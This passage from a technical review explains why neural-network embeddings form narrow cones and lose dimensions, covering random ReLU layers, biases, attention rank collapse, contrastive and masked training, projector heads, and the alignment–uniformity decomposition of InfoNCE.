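The output cosine exceeds the input cosine whenever ρ is below 1, so each layer reduces the angle between inputs. Even two opposite inputs become perpendicular after one layer. A pair of inputs that is more similar than another pair stays more similar, although the difference shrinks.

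The cone in an untrained network comes entirely from the ReLU. Nachum and colleagues point out that a wide random linear layer approximately preserves lengths and angles, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so stacking a few such layers leaves the cosines roughly unchanged.

### How fast the angle vanishes

The limit of this process is complete collapse, in which the network gives every input the same direction. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out how quickly a ReLU network approaches it. For a small angle θ (in radians) and layers of n neurons, they found

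ln sin²θ_{ℓ+1} ≈ ln sin²θ_ℓ − (2/(3π)) θ_ℓ − 2/n

where ℓ counts layers. In an infinitely wide network, the last term disappears. Each layer then reduces the angle by a fraction of about θ/(3π), which gets smaller as the angle does, and after many layers the angle is close to 3π/ℓ. Doubling the depth therefore only halves it.

The term 2/n comes from random fluctuations in layers of finite width, and it does not shrink with the angle. It multiplies the angle by about e^(−1/n) at every layer, so the angle eventually falls exponentially. With 256 neurons per layer, the two terms are equal when the angle is about 2 degrees, after roughly 170 layers. The cosine map therefore approximates networks well when they are much wider than they are deep. When Jakub and Nica simulated 5,000 networks of width 256, the finite-width formula matched the average angle, while the infinite-width formula predicted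 too slow a decline.

They also trained 45 architectures on three datasets of small images, ten times each. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle before training tended to be less accurate afterwards. But training lasted only one pass through the data, so the result may reflect slower early learning more than a lower limit on accuracy.

### Liang et al.'s first theorem and the role of biases

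Most layers also add a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. Liang and colleagues' first theorem covers a layer with both a random bias and a ReLU. Take two fixed vectors u and v, where u is r times as long as v, and a layer with d outputs whose weights and biases are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d. If

cos(u, v) < 2r/(1 + r²)

then the cosine is higher after the layer than before it, with probability at least 1 − O(1/d), meaning that the chance of failure shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d. For vectors of equal length the condition allows any cosine below 1. If one vector is twice as long as the other, it allows cosines below 0.8.

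The proof bounds the new cosine from below, up to a small error, by

(1 + u · v) / √((1 + ‖u‖²)(1 + ‖v‖²))

Each 1 in this expression comes from the shared bias. Without a bias, the bound is cos(u, v), the original cosine, so the proof no longer shows an increase. The proof therefore depends on the bias for the strict increase, even though the theorem is about ReLU layers. The cosine map shows that ReLU is enough to increase the cosine without a bias.

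Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, give the general rule. Before the activation function, the covariance between a neuron's values for two inputs x and x′ is

σ_w² (x · x′) + σ_b²

where σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances of the weights and biases. The bias adds the same constant for every pair of inputs, however different they are. For unit vectors under the theorem's conditions, this raises a cosine of ρ to (1 + ρ)/2 before the ReLU acts. Perpendicular inputs go from 0 to 0.5, and the ReLU then takes them to 0.61, about twice the value without a bias. After a second layer they reach 0.83. The gap between the cosine and 1 at least halves with every layer, so the approach to 1 is exponential even in a very wide network.

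Liang and colleagues tested how the activation function affects the cone in untrained networks. Each layer had 512 neurons, with weights and biases drawn from the same distribution as in the theorem, and the inputs were random vectors of 512 standard normal numbers. The average cosine similarity reached 0.99 after two layers with a sigmoid, but there was little cone effect without an activation function. They concluded that nonlinearity plays a crucial role.

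The linear network produces almost no cone because its inputs are long. A vector of 512 standard normal numbers has a squared length of about 512, and each layer's bias adds only 1 to the squared length and to the dot product between two vectors. After L linear layers, the average cosine is therefore about L/(512 + L), or 0.02 for ten layers. If the inputs were perpendicular and had length 1, it would be about L/(1 + L), or 0.91 for ten layers. Biases can therefore produce a cone without any nonlinearity if they are large compared with the signal.

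Both routes to a cone can be avoided. Burkholz and Dubatovka propose starting the network with no biases and with neurons in pairs whose weights are opposite in sign. One neuron in each pair passes on the positive part of a value and the other the negative part, and the next layer subtracts one from the other to recover the original value. The network then behaves like a linear one at the start of training, but it can learn nonlinear functions later. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, with up to ten hidden layers, networks started this way were more accurate than those started the standard way, particularly when they were deeper.

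### Why each random seed gives a different cone

The direction that an untrained network's embeddings share depends on its random weights. Two different random matrices would send the same mean vector from the previous layer in random directions, which in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Liang and colleagues initialised the same architecture with 25 different random seeds, passed the same inputs through each version, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings from each seed formed a separate cluster, whether the inputs were real or random. Such plots can exaggerate separation, but another of their measurements supports the result. In an untrained CLIP model, the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding was 1.19. By the identity in the previous section, the squared lengths of those means are the average cosines, 0.72 and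 0.67. If the means were perpendicular, they would be √(0.72 + 0.67), or 1.18, apart by Pythagoras' theorem. An untrained CLIP model therefore has a modality gap because its two encoders are initialised independently.

Their second theorem expresses the same idea as a division of variance. Consider one coordinate of a network's output, and let both the input and the network's random weights vary. The variance of that coordinate has two parts:

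total variance = average variance across inputs for fixed weights + variance across weights of the average output

The theorem assumes inputs of length 1 and the same Gaussian weights and biases as before. Under these assumptions, the second part, which comes from the choice of weights, makes up at least a fraction β of the total variance, where β is 1 minus the total variance of the previous layer's outputs for fixed weights. Since those outputs have a length close to 1, β is close to the average cosine between them. If the average cosine is 0.99, at least about 99% of the variance comes from the choice of weights rather than the choice of input. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* to argue that a homogeneous collection, such as chest X-rays, should occupy a narrower cone than everyday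 photographs.

The arrangement of inputs within the cone depends much less on the seed. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image in untrained vision networks. Networks with the same architecture but different seeds shared 83% of these neighbours on average, and networks from different architecture families shared about 54%. The cosine map gives a reason to expect this in wide networks, because it preserves the order of similarities and does not depend on the particular weights. Training changes the neighbours far more, with trained and untrained versions sharing only 19%.

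### Convolution and normalisation

A ResNet is a convolutional network, so its layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The cosine map does not describe these layers well. Nachum and colleagues showed that one random convolutional ReLU layer with many filters leaves the cosine between two natural images almost unchanged. They attribute this to the large areas of nearly uniform colour in photographs. In a simplified black-and-white image, a filter usually sees an entirely white or entirely black area. Two white areas already have a cosine of 1, which ReLU cannot increase, and black areas contribute nothing. For an input cosine of ρ, the mean output cosine must lie between max(ρ, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2. Photographs stay near the lower limit, while images of correlated random noise follow the cosine map.

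A single convolutional layer therefore does not account for the cosine of 0.99 in the untrained ResNet, which has many layers and ends by averaging each filter's output over all positions. This averaging probably matters a great deal, since it cancels the differences between positions but keeps the positive mean. It would also explain why random static gave an even higher cosine than photographs, because averages over many independent pixels are nearly the same for every image.

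Liang and colleagues note, based on a listing of the layers, that none of their three encoders ends in a ReLU. This is misleading for the ResNet, because the standard design applies a ReLU after adding the last skip connection, just before the averaging, so its embeddings cannot have negative coordinates. The CLIP encoders end in linear projections, and the untrained image encoder gave some pairs of photographs a negative cosine, as low as −0.17.

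All three encoders produce a cone even though they contain normalisation layers. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then rescales the vector. The subtraction removes only the part of the mean vector across inputs that is equal in every coordinate. This part makes up most of the mean vector directly after a first ReLU layer with evenly spread inputs. After a further random linear layer, the mean vector points in an arbitrary direction, so the subtraction removes only about 1/512 of its squared length.

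Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each coordinate, which removes the mean vector. The next ReLU introduces a new one, but the effect no longer builds up from layer to layer in the same way. Burkholz and Dubatovka cite a study of networks with batch normalisation in which the opposite problem appeared, and the covariance between outputs for different inputs decayed exponentially with depth. Such a network avoids an extreme cone, but its outputs no longer show which inputs were similar.

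### Residual connections and attention

A residual or skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. This slows the growth of the cone, because the sum still contains the original vector. Suppose a block consists of a ReLU layer followed by a random linear layer, and its output has the same norm as its input. If two inputs are perpendicular, their cosine is 0 and the cosine of the block's outputs is 0.318. Adding each input to its output gives two vectors with a cosine of 0.159, halfway between those values.

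Transformers also contain attention layers, which mix information among the tokens of a single input. Tokens are units such as word pieces or image patches, each with its own vector. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' linearly transformed vectors. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a single layer would give every token the same vector.

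Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a network made only of attention layers drives the tokens towards one vector at a remarkable speed. Let R₀ measure how far the tokens of an input are from being identical. After L layers with one set of attention weights each, the remaining difference R_L satisfies

R_L ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · R₀^(3^L)

where β is a limit on the size of the weight matrices and d is the dimension in which the layer compares tokens. If the first bracket equals 1 and R₀ is 0.1, the bound is 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. The cubing arises because similar tokens produce similar attention weights. When the tokens differ by a small amount R, their attention weights differ by an amount proportional to R², and applying those weights to differences of size R leaves R³. Researchers call this rank collapse,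 since a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

Real transformers keep their token representations from converging largely because of skip connections. When Dong and colleagues removed these connections from trained and untrained versions of three language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the representations converged quickly in all of them. In theory, the feed-forward layers between attention layers can also slow the convergence.

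*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes a proof that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to the maximum. This disproves an earlier claim by Dong and colleagues that layer normalisation has no effect on rank collapse. The position of the normalisation matters too. According to *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), untrained transformers that normalise after adding the skip connection start close to collapse, because attention raises the similarity between tokens at every layer and the feed-forward layers reduce it only slightly.

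The required strength of the skip connections depends on the network's depth. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derived this strength and tested their theory on untrained BERT models given short stories as input. The measured cosines between tokens closely matched the predictions at every layer. With weak skip connections and small initial attention weights, the tokens collapsed and a 60-layer model failed to train. Large attention weights prevented the collapse but caused another failure, in which each token attended to only a few others, chosen at random.

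Rank collapse among the tokens of one input does not by itself produce a cone, which requires embeddings of different inputs to point in similar directions. For example, all the tokens of a caption could merge into one vector that still differed from caption to caption. But attention and skip connections can contribute to a cone between inputs. CLIP's image transformer takes its embedding from an extra token that starts out identical for every image, and CLIP's text encoder takes its embedding from the marker at the end of the caption. Skip connections carry these shared starting vectors to the output. Random token sequences have no common end marker, which may be why their average cosine was only 0.41.

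### Effective dimension before training

Untrained networks also concentrate their variance in few directions. Zhang and colleagues passed captioned photographs from the same collection through an untrained CLIP model with 512 output dimensions. The effective dimension, meaning the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, was 25 for images and 230 for text.

The difference probably reflects the inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a few broad patterns of light and colour account for much of the variation between images. An untrained text encoder assigns every word piece its own random vector. Liang and colleagues' cosines fit this explanation. Their standard deviation was 0.21 in the untrained image encoder and 0.08 for text, and a wider spread is expected if the image embeddings varied along fewer directions. But the average cosines were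 similar, at 0.72 and 0.67.

To test whether depth alone reduces the effective dimension, Zhang and colleagues built a network of linear layers and ReLUs, 512 neurons wide, with random weights and no biases. They fed it 1,000 vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has no preferred direction, and computed the spectrum after every five layers. The effective dimension fell with depth, so this drop doesn't require any structure in the data.

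Part of this decline comes from the random matrices and would occur even without ReLU. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying by several of them compounds the differences. For inputs spread evenly over d dimensions, random-matrix theory gives a participation ratio of about d/(L + 1) after L square Gaussian matrices. With d = 512, the ratio falls to 256 after one layer and to about 47 after ten. If the inputs have a mean of zero, a linear network without biases keeps it at zero, so the average cosine stays at zero while the variance concentrates in fewer directions.

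## How contrastive training loses dimensions

Training can reduce the number of dimensions further, even with a loss that pushes embeddings apart. Jing and colleagues trained a SimCLR model with a ResNet-50 encoder and a two-layer projector on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and found near-zero singular values in it.

"Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning" proposes two causes for the lost dimensions. One is strong augmentation, where the random changes to the views are larger than the differences between images. The other is implicit regularisation, a tendency of gradient descent in networks with several layers to strengthen a few directions and leave the rest weak. Both derivations use small linear networks, and later work disputes part of the argument about augmentation.

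### Strong augmentation

The simplest case is a network with one linear layer, z = Wx, and no bias. Jing and colleagues left the embeddings unnormalised and used InfoNCE with −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2 as the similarity. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rate

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ_data − Σ_aug

The two matrices are weighted covariances:

Σ_data = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

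Σ_aug = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ

Here x′ᵢ is the other view of xᵢ, and αᵢⱼ is the softmax probability that the network assigns to candidate j when i is the anchor. Σ_data comes from the repulsion between negatives and stretches W along directions in which images differ. Σ_aug comes from the attraction between positives and shrinks W along directions in which two views of the same image differ.

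If X stays fixed, the solution is

W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt)

Along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λ, the weights at time t are e^(λt) times their initial size. Suppose the data variance is 1 in two directions, and the augmentation variance is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. The eigenvalues are then 0.5 and −1. By time 5, the weights have grown twelvefold in the first direction and shrunk to 0.7% of their initial size in the second.

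Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16 × 16 weight matrix. The inputs had equal variance in all 16 dimensions, and the augmentation added noise to eight of them. With strong enough noise, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

In real training, X changes because it contains the softmax probabilities, which depend on W. As the network learns to match the views, αᵢᵢ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach zero, and both covariances shrink. The exponential solution therefore describes a short stretch of training at best.

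### The loss landscape

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network. They worked out where the loss has its minima rather than following the weights over time. In a linear network, a direction disappears if the loss is lowest when that direction's weight is zero.

Take one direction with data variance a, augmentation variance c and weight w. Two views of the same image differ by 2c on average, in squared distance. Views of two different images differ by 2a + 2c, because both contain augmentation as well. When w is small, the loss is approximately, up to a constant,

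w²c − w²(a + c) = −w²a

Jing and colleagues' condition treats the data and augmentation variances as separate quantities. But if every view is augmented, the differences between images also include the augmentation, so it cancels out and moving w away from zero always lowers the loss.

For Gaussian data, including the next term of the expansion puts the minimum at

w² = a / (2(a + c)²)

With a = 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.5 without augmentation, 0.125 when c = 1 and 0.004 when c = 10. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero. In a simulation with 32-dimensional inputs, the smallest singular values followed this formula and did not vanish.

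The disagreement matters less for measured spectra than for the theory. At c = 10, the direction has 1/121 of the variance it would have without augmentation, so an effective dimension with a 99% threshold could easily leave it out.

Ziyin and colleagues also found that several ordinary features of training do allow a direction to vanish completely. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes any direction whose data variance is below the strength of the penalty. Normalising the embeddings lets strong augmentation remove a direction. In a simulation, the directions with the smallest data variances, about 0.2, collapsed well before the noise reached that level. Combining a bias with normalisation can cause complete collapse, because the bias alone can give the embeddings their required length and the network can then ignore its input.

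Leaving the positive out of InfoNCE's denominator can have the same effect. A small part of the augmentation term then no longer cancels, and a direction collapses when its augmentation variance is at least N times its data variance, where N is the number of training examples. This condition is hard to meet with a large dataset. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this version of the loss to SimCLR, but SimCLR's published formula keeps the positive in the denominator.

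Multiplying the repulsive part of the loss by a factor β below 1 gives much more control over when directions collapse. For small w, the loss becomes w²c − βw²(a + c), so a direction collapses once (1 − β)c reaches βa. With β = 0.5, for example, it collapses once the augmentation variance reaches the data variance. In a five-dimensional simulation, Ziyin and colleagues increased the noise and saw the directions collapse at the predicted points.

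Most contrastive training uses normalisation, biases and weight decay, so strong augmentation can still remove dimensions. Ziyin and colleagues found evidence of this in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs with SimCLR's loss, including normalisation and weight decay. They split the last layer's singular values into a larger and a smaller half, rescaled each half, and plotted the loss. As they strengthened the augmentation, the loss landscape changed from no collapse to dimensional collapse, and then to complete collapse.

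### Implicit regularisation

A model can also lose dimensions when augmentation is weak. Jing and colleagues added a second linear layer, so that z = W₂W₁x, and assumed that the data variance exceeds the augmentation variance in every direction. Under this assumption, every direction would grow in a one-layer model, but adding the second layer makes the directions grow at very different rates.

The process has two steps, alignment and growth. By singular value decomposition, each layer stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. At first, the output directions of W₁ have no particular relation to the input directions of W₂. But under gradient flow, the difference

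W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

does not change. If the weights keep growing, this constant difference becomes negligible next to them, so the two products become nearly equal and the directions of the two layers line up. A signal along one direction then passes through one singular value in each layer.

Once the layers align, the singular values σ₁ and σ₂ for a given direction follow

dσ₁/dt = x σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = x σ₂σ₁²

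where x is the strength of X along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on how strongly the other layer already transmits the signal. If the two singular values start out equal, they stay equal, and both equations become

dσ/dt = xσ³

With x fixed, the solution is

σ(t) = σ₀ / √(1 − 2xσ₀²t)

The table shows two directions that start at 0.5 and 0.1, with x = 1 for both. It compares their growth with that in a one-layer network, where growth is proportional to σ itself.

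| Time | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, strong direction | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Two layers, weak direction | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| One layer, strong direction | 0.50 | 1.36 | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| One layer, weak direction | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The strong direction stays five times as large as the weak one in the one-layer network, but becomes 22 times as large by time 1.9 in the two-layer network. The ratio between the variances of the two-layer network's embeddings in these directions is larger, because the signal passes through both layers and variance is a squared quantity. If the inputs have equal variance in both directions, this ratio rises from 625 to about 231,000.

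The weak direction, however, has grown slightly, and with x fixed it would also grow rapidly at around time 50. The strong direction would become infinite at time 2, which cannot happen in practice because X shrinks as the network learns to match the views. Growth in all directions then slows, and the weak direction stays close to its initial value. So although Jing and colleagues conclude that the covariance of the embeddings "becomes low-rank", their equations only show that weak directions grow more slowly than strong ones.

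More layers strengthen the effect. With L aligned layers that share the same singular values, the same calculation shows that each singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2L−1), or σ^5 for three layers. Jing and colleagues found more collapsed dimensions in deeper linear networks and none in single-layer ones. They saw a similar pattern when they put ReLUs between the layers. Random weight matrices already have unequal singular values before training, so some directions always start weaker and grow more slowly.

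The theory leaves out biases, normalisation and nonlinearities, and the worked solution holds X fixed. The proof of alignment requires each layer's singular values to be distinct. In randomly initialised networks, where some are nearly equal, Jing and colleagues expect only groups of directions to align. The argument that the constant difference becomes negligible is weakest for the directions that barely grow, the ones that matter for collapse. The theory also describes only how embeddings vary, so it does not determine whether collapsed embeddings form a cone.

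### Why a projector helps

SimCLR users discard the projector after training, so a collapse confined to its output does little harm. Jing and colleagues compared the 2,048-dimensional representations from two SimCLR models, one trained with a projector and one without, and found collapse only in the latter.

If the encoder's last layer and a linear projector align during training, the projector can be much simpler than a full matrix. Any rotation in it is redundant because the encoder can learn the same rotation. Only the singular values should matter, so a diagonal matrix, which just rescales each coordinate, should work as well as a full one. Training also pushes the projector towards low rank, so it could be made low-rank from the start.

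Jing and colleagues tested these ideas on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on the representation:

| Between the encoder and the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No projector | 51.5% |
| Trainable orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Trainable linear layer | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (fixed, low-rank and diagonal) | 62.7% |
| Trainable two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |

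An orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect, gave almost no improvement. The diagonal matrix scored within a point of the full linear layer, which supports the idea that the singular values account for most of the improvement.

DirectCLR removes the projector and computes the loss on a fixed subset of the representation's coordinates, which is equivalent to using a diagonal projector of ones and zeros. The other coordinates still contain useful information. A classifier trained only on the coordinates used in the loss reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the whole representation.

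The ignored coordinates are useful because of the skip connection in the encoder's last block. The gradient enters through the selected coordinates, passes back through the block's nonlinear layers, and spreads to every coordinate of the block's input. The skip connection then carries that input directly to the output. Choosing a different random group of coordinates at each training step reduced accuracy to 43.0%. This is consistent with the theory, in which alignment depends on the same directions persisting.

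The last block of the encoder therefore acts as a nonlinear projector in DirectCLR. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why nonlinear projectors prevent collapse in the representation. The two-layer projector was the most accurate by nearly four points.

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact account of what the representation keeps, using a two-layer linear network whose first layer is the encoder and whose second is the projector. The paper uses the spectral contrastive loss, which replaces InfoNCE's softmax with a penalty on squared dot products between negatives. At the solution with the smallest weights, the two layers have the same singular values, so the singular values of the whole network are the squares of the encoder's. Squaring increases the ratios between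 unequal values, so the features are weighted more unequally after the projector than before it.

In their model, each coordinate of the input is a feature of size φ, and augmentation randomises its sign with probability α. Augmentation also adds noise of variance s² to every coordinate. For the features that the network learns, the weight in the embedding is

(1 − α)φ / (φ² + s²)

and the weight in the representation is the square root of that. With φ and s² both equal to 1, a feature that augmentation never randomises has a weight of 0.5 in the embedding, and one that it randomises 90% of the time has a weight of 0.05. In the representation, the weights are 0.71 and 0.22, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 3.

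This fits the earlier SimCLR experiment, in which a classifier could recover an image's rotation from the representation but barely from the embedding. According to Xue and colleagues, the representation is the better choice if augmentation heavily disrupts the useful feature, or if that feature is unusually weak or strong in the training data. They confirmed this by adding handwritten digits to small photographs and varying how strong the digits were and how much augmentation disrupted them.

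However, a linear projector can only reduce the inequality. If a feature has zero weight in the embedding, it has zero weight in the representation too. Xue and colleagues show that with nonlinear layers, the encoder can learn features that are absent after the projector. This may partly explain why the two-layer projector did so much better than the linear one.

### Rank loss in the last layer

If projectors help by absorbing the collapse, the encoder's last layer should collapse when there is no projector. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared the spectra of individual layers in ResNets trained with SimCLR on three image datasets. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapsed, but the spectrum of the layer before it was almost the same as in a network with a projector. With a projector, the very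 small singular values were in the projector's last layer, so in both cases rank was lost mainly in the layer whose output was used to compute the contrastive loss.

This explanation uses a fact about linear layers. If the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W vary in every direction, its outputs can have zero variance along a direction p only if Wᵀp = 0, meaning that the weights cancel along p. So a sudden loss of rank between two layers must come from the later layer's weights. This locates the collapse but does not explain why training produces such weights. Real inputs also vary very little in some directions, so small output variances can come from a poor match between the weights and the inputs.

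To test the explanation, Manna and colleagues added a penalty to the last layer only:

‖WWᵀ − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so it discourages the weights from cancelling. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of SimCLR without a projector from 45.82% to 46.82%. Applying a similar penalty to the whole encoder lowered accuracy to 44.68%.

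These results favour treating only the last layer, but the gain is only one point. A two-layer projector added 15 points in Jing and colleagues' experiments on the full ImageNet. Either the penalty restores only a little of the lost rank, or projectors do more than prevent collapse.

In another experiment, they imposed a collapse by fixing some of the encoder's 512 output coordinates at a constant value throughout training. With 112 coordinates fixed at 0, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 84.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Fixing another 200 coordinates at 0 lowered accuracy by only one point, to 83.2%. But fixing the original 112 coordinates at 1 instead of 0 lowered it by more than four points, to 79.8%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

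The number of constant directions therefore mattered less than the embeddings' value along them. A nonzero value adds the same component to every embedding, which raises the cosine similarity between unrelated images. However, these coordinates were constant by design, and the spectra looked different from those of a natural collapse.

### Large learning rates

The loss-landscape analysis locates the minima but doesn't show whether training reaches them. In the model studied by Ziyin and colleagues, the collapsed solutions are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Ziyin and colleagues note that a large learning rate or a small batch can lead training to a saddle point.

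Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, show that training with InfoNCE can get stuck in a collapsed state. Suppose that all the normalised embeddings lie on one line through the origin, so that each equals either z or −z. Every push and pull on an embedding then acts along that line and can only change the embedding's length. Normalisation cancels any change in length, so the gradient is zero, and a network that reaches this state stays there unless something disturbs it.

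One simulation used 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with the positives already merged and a temperature of 0.1. Repulsion spread the points out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. At a learning rate of 1, the points collapsed into one dimension, while their mean shifted and their variance fell.

Overshooting is a likely reason. Each point moves away from a weighted average of the others, and if the points have a nonzero mean, these averages all lie in roughly the same direction. Small steps reduce the mean, but large steps can carry all the points past the origin together, leaving them with a larger mean on the other side. The simulation is better evidence than the paper's formula for the safe range of learning rates, because the derivation mistakenly replaces 1 − (2η/τ)β with (1 − 2η/τ)β, where η is the learning rate and β depends on the embeddings.

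In full-size networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, accuracy with the standard losses dropped sharply at a learning rate of 10. This looks like complete collapse, although accuracy alone cannot confirm it. Such a collapse probably does not explain the missing dimensions in Jing and colleagues' SimCLR model, which was trained with a standard recipe and reached 66.5% accuracy.

### Collapse without a contrastive loss

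Dimensional collapse also occurs in networks trained without negatives, as Hua and colleagues found when they introduced the term. Li, Efros and Pathak, in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, studied SimSiam, which trains a network to predict its own output for one view of an image from another view. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, each for 500,000 steps. There was no collapse with 1% of the images, but with 5% or more, roughly the last 80 of the representation's 512 singular values were close to zero.

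SimSiam also has a projector, but here the collapse reached the representation, so a projector does not always protect the encoder. Li, Efros and Pathak attribute the collapse to networks that are too small for their data, and width seemed to matter more than depth. A ResNet-34 reached 16.8% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the shallower ResNet-18. A 26-layer network with a 2,048-dimensional representation reached 61.7%, despite having fewer parameters than the ResNet-34. Li and colleagues suggest that each additional narrow layer can lose more information.

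Masked pre-training hides part of each image and trains an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the hidden part from the rest, without comparing embeddings. Complete collapse would make this impossible, since the decoder would have to produce the same reconstruction for every image. But *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) proves that reconstruction can be perfect even with dimensional collapse.

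The paper's example is a dataset in which each image consists of one patch repeated many times, with a different patch for each image. Any visible patch identifies the image, so the encoder can give image i the embedding Qᵢv, where v is a fixed vector and Qᵢ is a number unique to that image. A sufficiently powerful decoder can then look up the image from Qᵢ. The loss is zero even though every embedding lies on a single line.

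That example shows only that collapse is possible, so they also measured it in practice. They trained masked autoencoders, a standard form of masked pre-training, on ImageNet-100, and the effective rank of the encoder's output fell during training. They argue that masking implicitly creates positive pairs. If two partial views have to predict the same hidden content, training pulls their outputs together, much as a contrastive loss does with two views of an image. But masked training has nothing that pushes the outputs of unrelated images apart.

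Adding a small repulsive term, the squared dot product between the embeddings of unrelated images, raised the effective rank substantially. This suggests that attraction without enough repulsion is a cause of collapse in masked pre-training, whereas implicit regularisation in linear networks can cause collapse without any attraction. With the repulsive term, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet-100 rose from 61.2% to 67.5% for the smaller of the two encoders tested. When the whole encoder was trained further with labels, accuracy was almost the same with the term (86.8%) as without it (86.9%).

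## What contrastive training does to the cone

An untrained encoder's embeddings already form a cone. A contrastive loss pushes unmatched embeddings apart, and with a single encoder, the loss can reach its minimum only if the cone disappears. But when images and text have separate encoders, training can reach a very low loss while the images stay in one cone and the texts in another.

### Alignment and uniformity

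In 2020, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola split the InfoNCE loss into two parts. In the notation of Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026), in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, the loss minus log N approaches the following limit as the number of candidates N grows:

−(1/τ) E[u · v] + E_u log E_w exp(u · w / τ)

Here u and v are the embeddings of two views of the same input, w is the embedding of an unrelated input, and E stands for an average over the data. The first part measures alignment and is lowest when both views of every input have the same embedding. The second part measures uniformity and depends only on how the embeddings are distributed over the sphere. Wang and Isola proved that it is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly.

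This is the full sphere described earlier, so an encoder that minimised both parts at once would produce no cone, and its embeddings would use every dimension.

How much a cone raises the loss depends heavily on the temperature. If the two views of each input share one embedding and there are 4,096 candidates, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.19 for the full sphere and 3.98 for the full cone. At 0.01, it is practically zero for both. In the cone, the positive's cosine of 1 exceeds the negatives' typical cosine of 0.56 by 0.44. Dividing by 0.01 turns this into a margin of 44, which is far too large for 4,096 candidates to raise the loss noticeably. So once a network can match views reliably at a low temperature, leaving the cone barely lowers its loss.

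Augmentation complicates this picture because it can make perfect alignment impossible. Betser and colleagues prove that

E[u · v] ≤ η + (1 − η) ‖z̄‖²

where z̄ is the mean vector and η, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a view depends on the original input. It is 1 if the original determines the view completely and 0 if the two are independent. The limit on alignment rises with ‖z̄‖², the average cosine. With η = 0.6, the limit is 0.6 without a cone and 0.825 for the full cone.

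A cone could therefore improve alignment, but it worsens uniformity by more. The logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average exponent, so the uniformity part of the loss is at least ‖z̄‖²/τ, while the gain in alignment is at most (1 − η)‖z̄‖²/τ. If evenly distributed embeddings can reach an alignment of η, then for 512 dimensions, a temperature of 0.1 and η = 0.6, these bounds rule out an average cosine above about 0.016 at the minimum of the loss.

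### Near-Gaussian embeddings

If embeddings evenly cover the unit sphere in d dimensions, and d is large, each coordinate is nearly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Betser and colleagues use this to explain why contrastive embeddings often look Gaussian. They give two arguments that the embeddings should come to cover the sphere evenly.

One argument assumes that alignment stops improving at some fixed level during training, leaving only the uniformity part of the loss to reduce. Extending the result to embeddings before normalisation also requires their lengths to be nearly equal. The other argument drops both assumptions but adds a term to the loss, which can be very weak in high dimensions, that penalises long embeddings and rewards high entropy. It also assumes that evenly distributed embeddings can come arbitrarily close to an alignment of η as the dimension grows. Both arguments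 describe the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, and neither proves that gradient descent reaches it.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, 96% of a contrastively trained ResNet-18's coordinates passed a test for normality, compared with only 6% when the same architecture was trained with labels. In a pre-trained CLIP model, about 96% of image coordinates and 94% of text coordinates passed.

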